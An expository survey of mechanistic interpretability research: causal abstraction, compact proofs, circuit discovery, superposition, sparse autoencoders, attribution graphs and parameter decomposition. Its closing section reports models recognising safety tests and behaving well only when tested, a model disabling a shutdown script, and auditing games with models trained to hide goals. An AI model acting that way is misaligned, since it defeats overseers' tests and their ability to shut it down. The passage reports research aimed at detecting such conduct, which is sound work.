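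Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for raw activations, since we can rerun the same prompt with one value changed, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Their view is more convincing for concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had considered it more harmful, we need to know which change to the activations alters perceived harmfulness and nothing else.

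Causal representation learning studies when this is possible. Researchers in this field look for the hidden variables that produced some data, and prove the conditions under which only one answer fits, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of the variables. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a modified sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in one or more unknown concepts. The method provably recovers sentiment as a separate variable if sentiment sometimes changes without the topic, but the theory predicts that it will recover only a mixture if the two always change together.

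What we can identify therefore depends on what we can vary. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Likewise, a new kind of experiment on a network might separate explanations that now seem equivalent. The guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, and for a large model it is difficult to check whether the training texts varied in the required way.

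### Recognising the same algorithm in two networks

Researchers may be able to tell that two networks run the same algorithm without knowing what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test based on the idea that two algorithms are equivalent if the same networks can implement both.

1. Make two variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm alone.
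2. Check whether the first network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the second network. Resemblance here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same with the roles of the networks reversed.
4. Repeat this *n* times and count the cases, *s*, in which a network's own variants were closer.

The score, which they call congruity, is

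congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the networks run different algorithms, their own variants should always be closer. There are two comparisons per round, so *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. If they run the same algorithm, each comparison is like a coin toss, *s* is about *n*, and the score is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sorted the list and two that counted its elements. They turned each algorithm into 100 different transformers, and the test correctly gave high scores to networks with the same algorithm. It also detected similarities between related algorithms. The four sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting ones.

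The next test used the task of naming which of two people receives something, with models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters were found to be equivalent, so for this task it might be enough to explain the smaller one. There were some exceptions, such as an unexplained similarity between the smallest Pythia model and one of the GPT-2 models.

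If this holds for other tasks, researchers could save a lot of work by studying a small model and transferring the explanation to a large one. But Sun and Toneva had to know the circuit before they could make the variants. If a behaviour has dozens of valid circuits, as XOR did, the score may depend on which circuit they start from.

They also compared GPT-2's text prediction with the simpler task of identifying parts of speech. Predicting end-of-sentence punctuation was more congruent with identifying parts of speech than predicting words in general was, which scored 0.48. This is suggestive, but similar activations are fairly weak evidence of similar algorithms when nobody knows either algorithm.

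### Turning an explanation into a proof

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and no other processing layers. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

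The explanation is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and the position of the numbers hardly matters.

Anyone can prove the accuracy of such a network without an explanation by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this soon becomes impossible. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs. Each has a program that calculates a number *b* from the network's weights, and an argument that the following holds for any network of this design:

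accuracy ≥ *b*

They measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic it requires, and its tightness by how close *b* comes to the true accuracy.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
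| Also replace two components with simple approximations | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 61.0% |

The second proof uses an explanation of the network to reduce the number of lists it must check. For example, because attention produces a weighted average, the network must get the list 3, 17, 40, 25 right if it gets right every list that includes 40, ends in 25, and contains no other numbers except 3, or no others except 17. So the proof has to check only lists with at most three different numbers. This makes it about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

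Shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume the worst about anything they leave out. Suppose one component contributes 10*y* to a score and another contributes −10*y* plus a tiny amount that varies, where *y* is 0 or 1. The sum is always close to 0. But if we find the lowest value of each component separately, we get 0 and about −10, and conclude that the sum could be as low as about −10. This bound is too low because it lets *y* be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second. If we know that the second component depends mainly on *y*, we can combine the two terms first and get a much better bound. In the third proof, tricks of this kind raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

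Proof length and the strength of the guarantee give an unusually objective way to grade explanations. A vague explanation doesn't shorten the proof, and a wrong one weakens the guarantee. Some of the proofs assumed that a matrix that determines attention varies in only one direction, corresponding to the size of the number. Guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption, but the relationship was loose. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

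Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle that could be serious for larger models. Networks contain small irregularities that look like noise, and nobody has a short explanation of why they don't add up. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is usually around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule that out. Errors can also multiply when they pass through several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix behind the attention scores separately. The real error stayed small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. This network had one layer, and a large language model can have a hundred or more.

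One suggested alternative is to estimate the typical effect of errors instead of their worst case. We might assume that errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This would give an estimate, not a proof, and it could fail if the errors were correlated in some rare situation that mattered.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) has since recommended compact proofs for evaluating mechanistic explanations from any source, because the proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. It cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). In principle, the method could cover any behaviour that someone can specify formally, which is easy for picking the largest number but hard for being honest. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks, which they already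 understood well.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Compact proofs start from an explanation that somebody has already found. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to find one. A network with 300 components has 2³⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues investigated whether any method could find an explanation without trying them all.

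Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, networks of plain stacked layers that also form part of most transformers. This means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Many versions remain intractable even if we restrict features of the network or the circuit, or accept an approximate answer.

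These worst-case results imply that any fast method for finding the smallest circuit must fail on some networks, so the circuit it finds isn't guaranteed to be the smallest. They don't imply that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Engineers routinely solve scheduling problems that are intractable in the same sense, because real schedules have structure that the worst cases lack. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, but nobody has shown that they do.

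The difficulty also depends on what is being explained. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studied explanations that consist of a set of inputs sufficient to fix a model's decision with high probability. Explaining a model in general is sometimes easier than explaining a single decision.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady income or a long credit history. Half of all applicants have a steady income and, independently, half have a long credit history. An applicant with no steady income but a long history gets a loan. If we knew nothing about this applicant, the chance of approval would be 3/4, but learning that they have no steady income lowers it to 1/2. Adding a fact has made the explanation of this approval worse, so we can't build a good explanation simply by adding facts one at a time. Averaged over all applicants, though, extra facts never make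 explanations worse. Two random applicants get the same decision with probability 5/8, and this rises to 3/4 if they have the same income status.

Bassan and colleagues use this property to prove that some general explanations are fast to compute even for neural networks, although the corresponding explanations of single decisions are intractable. The results on fast computation for neural networks apply to a fixed dataset, so they guarantee nothing about inputs outside it. They also concern the model's inputs, not its circuits.

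One way to make the search for a minimal circuit easier is to accept a weaker form of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a circuit can be minimal and illustrates them with a toy network that outputs its second input. The network combines six components by XOR: A copies the second input, B and C each copy the first, D and E each compute the XOR of the two inputs, and F is always 0.

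| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | A, B, C, D, E |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | A |

Adolfi and colleagues found a fast way to find quasi-minimal circuits. It uses binary search to find a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit, which takes about ten tests for a network with 1,000 components. But the resulting circuit may include many unnecessary components. Even subset-minimality doesn't make a circuit unique. In the toy network, five circuits are subset-minimal: A alone, and any pair that combines B or C with D or E. The pairs reach the right answer in a different way from A. Niels and Iván,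 in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, report a similar problem with the criteria from a well-known study of the task with two names. A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by those criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and it may fail on inputs just outside the sample. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a continuous range. They placed a copy of the circuit alongside the full network, gave both the same input, and used the verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set amount. Then they went through the components one by one and removed each if the proof still succeeded without it.

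| Network's task | Components | Average size, from samples | Average size, with proof | Sampled circuits that passed the verifier | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
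| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

A filter is a component that detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. The ordinary method took less than half a second on average, but most of its circuits stopped matching the network under at least one tiny change to the images. The proved circuits matched the network for every change in the range and were only slightly larger.

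In these experiments, Hadad and colleagues set the omitted components to zero. They also proved a stronger guarantee, that the circuit works whatever values those components take, as long as the network could produce those values on inputs in the range. If a circuit has both guarantees, and any mixture of values from different inputs is a possible state of the network, adding components cannot break the circuit. Under these conditions, removing components one at a time always gives a subset-minimal circuit. That circuit may not be the only one, because the result can depend on the order in which the method tries the components.

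The guarantees cover very little of what each network does. Each one covers only three images of one class (or three runway images, for the aircraft network) and small changes to their pixels. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes five times as large for the handwritten digits, the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. For the aircraft network, doubling the size of the changes raised the average to 7.9 of 8 filters. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve. But a circuit that includes nearly the whole network hardly simplifies it, and a faster verifier might not make these circuits much smaller.

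## Features and circuits, an explanation built from small parts

Researchers can't yet prove much about a large language model or list all of its possible circuits. Many hope to explain such models from the bottom up instead, by finding their smallest meaningful parts and working out how these connect. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based this programme on three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
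- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

If the first two claims held throughout a network, a list of its features and the weights between them would explain the whole network. If the third held, researchers would not have to start again with every new model. Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to an early version of cell theory, one of whose three claims turned out to be badly wrong.

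Olah and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. Later neurons use these to detect circles and spirals, and the weights that build a curve detector from simpler ones are laid out along a curve. The researchers also set the weights of some curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test, because a wrong explanation would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

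They found curve detectors in every substantial vision model they examined closely, which supports the third claim. The evidence from language models seems more mixed, since GPT-2 and Pythia have different circuits for the task with two names.

InceptionV1 also had neurons that didn't correspond to a single feature. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network was spreading features across many neurons to fit more of them in, and they called this superposition.

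### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition now means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks, where the features formed regular shapes such as pairs, triangles and pentagons.

The triangle is easy to work through. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to store three features. At most two directions can be at right angles, so the network spaces three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

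*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the features have values *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the activations are

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃

The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The reading for the first feature is therefore

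*f*₁ − 0.5*f*₂ − 0.5*f*₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. Many networks set negative numbers to zero, which removes some of it.

| Feature values | Readings | Readings with negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is active, too low when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Suppose the three features are independent. If each is active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to more than half.

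How many features a layer can hold also depends on how the network reads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, reports that if a single linear readout must work for every combination of active features, the width needed grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. More elaborate readouts need a width roughly proportional to that number. For some families of tasks, computing new features also takes more width than storing them, so the number a layer can store may overstate how many it can use. *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

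### Training a sparse autoencoder

We chose the directions in the triangle ourselves, but in a trained network researchers can see only the activations and have to estimate the features from them. A sparse autoencoder does this as follows.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations *h* at one layer.
2. An encoder turns each *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *a* = max(0, *W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ).
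3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from these strengths, *ĥ* = *W*_d *a* + *b*_d. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature, and usually has a fixed length of 1.
4. The training program calculates a loss, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + …). The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. The number λ sets the balance between them.
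5. The program adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss, and repeats this for many activations. The original model doesn't change.
6. Researchers, or another language model, look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

The penalty on active features makes the autoencoder underestimate their strength. Suppose only one feature is active, with a true strength of 1, and the autoencoder has found its direction. If the autoencoder assigns it a strength of *a*, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The loss is lowest when *a* = 1 − λ/2, which is less than the true strength.

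It can also produce features that the layer doesn't store. In the triangle, *w*₁ + *w*₂ has a length of 1. When the first two features are both active, the penalty for rebuilding the activations exactly is 2λ if the autoencoder uses both features, but only λ if it has an extra feature pointing in the combined direction. If the two often occur together, training favours the extra feature, even though the layer stores only three. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of merging among the reasons to doubt that sparser features are always easier to interpret.

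### Planning a rhyme

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder has a similar design, but it learns to predict what a layer will output from what the layer receives. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version behind the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It stands in for the model's processing layers (the ones that work on each position in the text separately), and a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one:

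*a*^ℓ = *J*(*W*ₑ^ℓ *x*^ℓ)

*ŷ*^ℓ = *W*_d^(1→ℓ) *a*¹ + *W*_d^(2→ℓ) *a*² + … + *W*_d^(ℓ→ℓ) *a*^ℓ

Here *x*^ℓ is the input to layer ℓ, *ŷ*^ℓ is the predicted output, and *J* sets any feature strength below a threshold to zero. Training again balances accuracy against the number and strength of active features.

To explain one output, researchers then build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influenced one another.

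1. They run the prompt and note which features are active. Wherever the transcoder's predictions are wrong, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
2. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for this prompt, so that each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones.
3. They draw an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* with strength *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ. If *s* has a strength of 4 and the weight between them is 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 2.
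4. They remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group similar features by hand and test the main steps by changing those features in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also tried changing these features at other positions, but only changes at the line break affected the last word.

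The result is impressive partly because the researchers hadn't guessed it. With causal abstraction, someone has to propose an algorithm before it can be tested, but researchers can use an attribution graph to find a candidate.

However, the method succeeds on only about a quarter of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Even when it succeeded, the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

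Attention is one of the largest gaps in attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on option B, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Error nodes can leave equally large gaps. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

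### Errors, split features and missing concepts

Researchers can measure how much a set of features misses by putting the reconstruction back into the model.

| Model | What researchers replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Activations at one layer, with 16 million features | Predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power |
| GPT-2 small | Activations, using autoencoders trained on general text | Performance fell by 40% |
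| GPT-2 small | Activations, using autoencoders trained on data from the task | Performance fell by 10% |
| An 18-layer research model | All processing layers, with 10 million features | 11.5% reconstruction error, and the same next token on half of the test prompts |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | All processing layers, with 30 million features | 21.7% reconstruction error |

Sharkey and colleagues report the first three results, and Ameisen and colleagues the others. The match on half of the prompts is a little better than it looks, because Ameisen and colleagues left out easy cases in which the original model was more than 80% confident. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of the autoencoders' error can be predicted from the activations, so they are probably missing some real structure. Errors also build up. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the 18-layer model and its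 stand-in, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged badly over many layers.

Larger dictionaries reduce these errors but tend to split features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the dictionary grew. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, leaving something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

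The features also depend on the random seed and the text used to train the dictionary. Shi and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both list instability between seeds as a known failure. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on chats had good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on general text usually did not. Shi and colleagues also cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions belong to the model.

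Practical results have been mixed. Sharkey and colleagues cite one success, in which a single feature indicated whether test sentences were grammatical more accurately than the test's official labels did. More often, no small set of features matched the concept that researchers needed. The model might not use that concept, the dictionary might be too small, or the dictionary's training text might be too narrow, and it is hard to tell which. Two laboratories have since stopped making complete explanation their top priority.

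### The missing definition of a feature

Sharkey and colleagues consider the nature of features one of the most significant open questions in the field, and say that nobody has a satisfying formal definition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for example, describe a feature both as any interpretable property encoded in neurons and as a direction in activation space, but these descriptions don't always match. The combined direction in the triangle doesn't correspond to a fourth feature of the network, and some properties seem to need more than one dimension. Researchers also often use "feature" for whatever an autoencoder finds, which is why some prefer to call those "latents".

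Shi and colleagues use a precise definition of superposition. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can recover each one to within a specified error. This definition works well for toy models, where the features are known. It can't be used to find out which features a trained network has, because it requires a list of them.

Without a definition of a feature, it is hard to say whether splitting is a mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku might have one feature for saying "during" that the transcoder broke up, or it might handle several contexts separately. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that useful concepts exist at several levels of generality, and that dictionaries should represent them in a hierarchy instead of a flat list.

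Sharkey and colleagues also point out that confused concepts can be useful, and the rhyme experiment supports this. The features for "rabbit" predicted what would happen when researchers suppressed them, even though it is still unclear what a feature is. But an explanation of a whole model has to be complete, and nobody can check whether a list of features is complete without knowing what counts as a feature.

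### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Another objection in *Open Problems* is that autoencoders and transcoders analyse the numbers that go into and out of a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms are in the weights. Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called VPD and applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

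VPD writes each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the activations point along one direction, *v*, and writes a proportional amount along another, *u*. There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method allows for superposition. Training favors pieces that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few that matter for any given input.

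To decide which pieces matter, a second network gives each one an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. The method then multiplies the piece by a number *m*, where

*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can stay, shrink or disappear, and the model's output should hardly change. VPD chooses some values of *m* at random and searches for others that damage the output as much as possible.

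VPD has to test removing many combinations of pieces because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. If we remove both, the score doesn't change, so they might look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the score by 5. VPD would count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 pieces. It used 9,972 of them, with an average of 205 at each position in the text. VPD also seems to avoid splitting: in four further runs, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, although the largest run allowed eight times as many as the smallest. Transcoders trained on the same model used most of the features available to them. VPD can also analyse attention, which the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku could not explain. One pair of pieces seems to direct attention to the previous word, and its effect is spread over several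 attention heads.

The decomposition is still far from faithful. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that mattered for each input, the small model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its original training. When they set the other pieces to random strengths, it did about as well as it had after 27%. The search for damaging combinations gave worse results, with the outputs' divergence from the original (0 if identical) rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore strongly affect the model's output.

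Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their understanding by editing the model. In an example they describe as cherry-picked, they changed the output of a part that was active at the start of emoticons so that the model would predict a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, later used a different form of the method to decompose weights in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 120 times as many parameters as Bushnaq and colleagues' model. They tied each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, because many different decompositions would otherwise fit. They then combined pieces into circuits and recovered mechanisms for the task with two names. This is encouraging, but the pieces again depend on a choice of features, so the missing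 definition of a feature matters here too.

### Joining the graphs into one account

Ameisen and colleagues want circuits whose units are interpretable on every input and whose connections hold on every input, but they acknowledge that an attribution graph is valid only for the prompt it was built for.

The transcoder does have connections that don't depend on the prompt. For two features *s* and *t*, multiplying the direction *s* writes to by the direction *t* reads from gives a "virtual weight" *V*ₛₜ. But superposition makes many of these weights misleading. When millions of features share a space, most pairs overlap at least slightly, as the directions in the triangle do. Two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active on the same input and so never affect each other.

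Ameisen and colleagues tried to correct for this by taking into account how often the features are active together:

corrected weight = *V*ₛₜ × average(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / average(*a*ₜ)

If two features are never active together, the corrected weight between them is zero. This removed many meaningless connections from a feature for naming games. It also removes any connection through which one feature always switches another off, since those two are never active together either. Such connections matter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for being unable to answer a question are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them.

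The correction isn't necessary if researchers study a narrow enough subject. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections then made sense. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer. Another has a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which activates features for answers that end in 5. Features for adding 7 and 8 also activate the "ends in 5" features, so one set of connections helps explain many sums.

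This is a step from single prompts towards a general account, but addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can check every input and know what the right answers mean. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features when they looked only at passages of ordinary text, and at first thought a feature for 6 + 9 was one for answers ending in 5. The virtual weights also leave out every connection that passes through attention.

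A global account also needs a rule for combining explanations, and parameter decomposition suggests one. Suppose the model needs the pieces in set *S*₁ for input *x*₁, and those in *S*₂ for input *x*₂. Write *f*(*x* | *S*) for the output with only the pieces in *S*. If extra pieces never do any harm, then

*f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁)

*f*(*x*₂ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₂)

Under this rule, the two sets together still give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of, say, how the model closes brackets, and keep merging until they had covered the whole model. The rule also excludes cheating by inventing a separate piece for every training example, chosen to reproduce that example's output. Each piece would work alone, but adding a second would generally ruin the result.

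This is a more explicit rule for combining circuits than causal abstraction or Shapley values provide. But it relies on extra pieces being harmless, and the search for damaging combinations showed that they sometimes aren't. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They think requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a thorough enough search can find combinations of unused pieces whose tiny amounts of noise add up to change the output.

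Even a perfect merger would leave out the function that relates one part to another. The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew, like those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, show only how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how pieces combine in the nonlinear parts of the network.

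Human work is another obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that an experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take one person roughly six months to a year. Computing power seems less of a limit, since Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on a single high-end chip. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let anyone produce graphs for popular open models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. These efforts produce more graphs, but somebody still has to interpret and connect them. Bushnaq and colleagues have traced only a few behaviours by hand, including closing brackets and choosing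 between "his" and "her", and hope to automate that work.

By late 2026, researchers had a partial general account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They had also divided nearly all the weight matrices of one small language model into pieces and could interpret most of the pieces individually, but they had not explained what the pieces compute together.

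## Why two laboratories no longer put complete explanation first

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to aim to explain neural networks completely, starting from their parts. DeepMind's team announced a change of course in December 2025, and Anthropic's a year later. Both still study how models work internally, but they now favour problems where they expect their work to make AI systems safer fairly soon. Their reasons are mostly about what is useful now rather than whether a complete explanation is possible.

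### Google DeepMind picks problems it can measure

On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, announced that DeepMind's team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, a problem whose solution would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Because the models that matter most don't exist yet, researchers also choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should show whether the research is making progress.

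If the North Star is to find evidence that a model is scheming against its developers, one suitable proxy is an auditing game. In this game, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it.

Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, began with case studies that had influenced the change. The main example in the announcement comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Interpretability had partly repaired a broken safety test without anything close to a full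 account of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than a simple steering vector, despite the effort the field had put into them.

DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error needed to be or what a given improvement would make possible. The team learned more from trying the features on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. It concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for finding things researchers weren't looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

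The team also now tries the simplest method first. In one of its experiments, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that it will be shut down before it can finish them. Models sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The team read the written reasoning of the model it was testing, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that conflicting instructions explained what looked like self-preservation. The model couldn't follow both instructions and sometimes gave priority to the maths. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This answered their question, so they stopped without examining the model's activations.

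Because of this approach, the team has given sparse autoencoders a lower priority and no longer aims to reduce their reconstruction error. It also expects stronger justification for studying toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models. Much of the evidence on causal abstraction and the uniqueness of circuits comes from such models.

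The team still develops new methods where the standard ones fail on an important task. It also leaves room for research driven by curiosity, but aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. If researchers have found no proxy task by their deadline, the team advises them to extend it only once. Smith and colleagues can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time, and they don't want everyone to abandon those goals. Team members differ on how much weight to give basic science.

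### Anthropic turns to monitoring and investigations

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main long-term goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, as in its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

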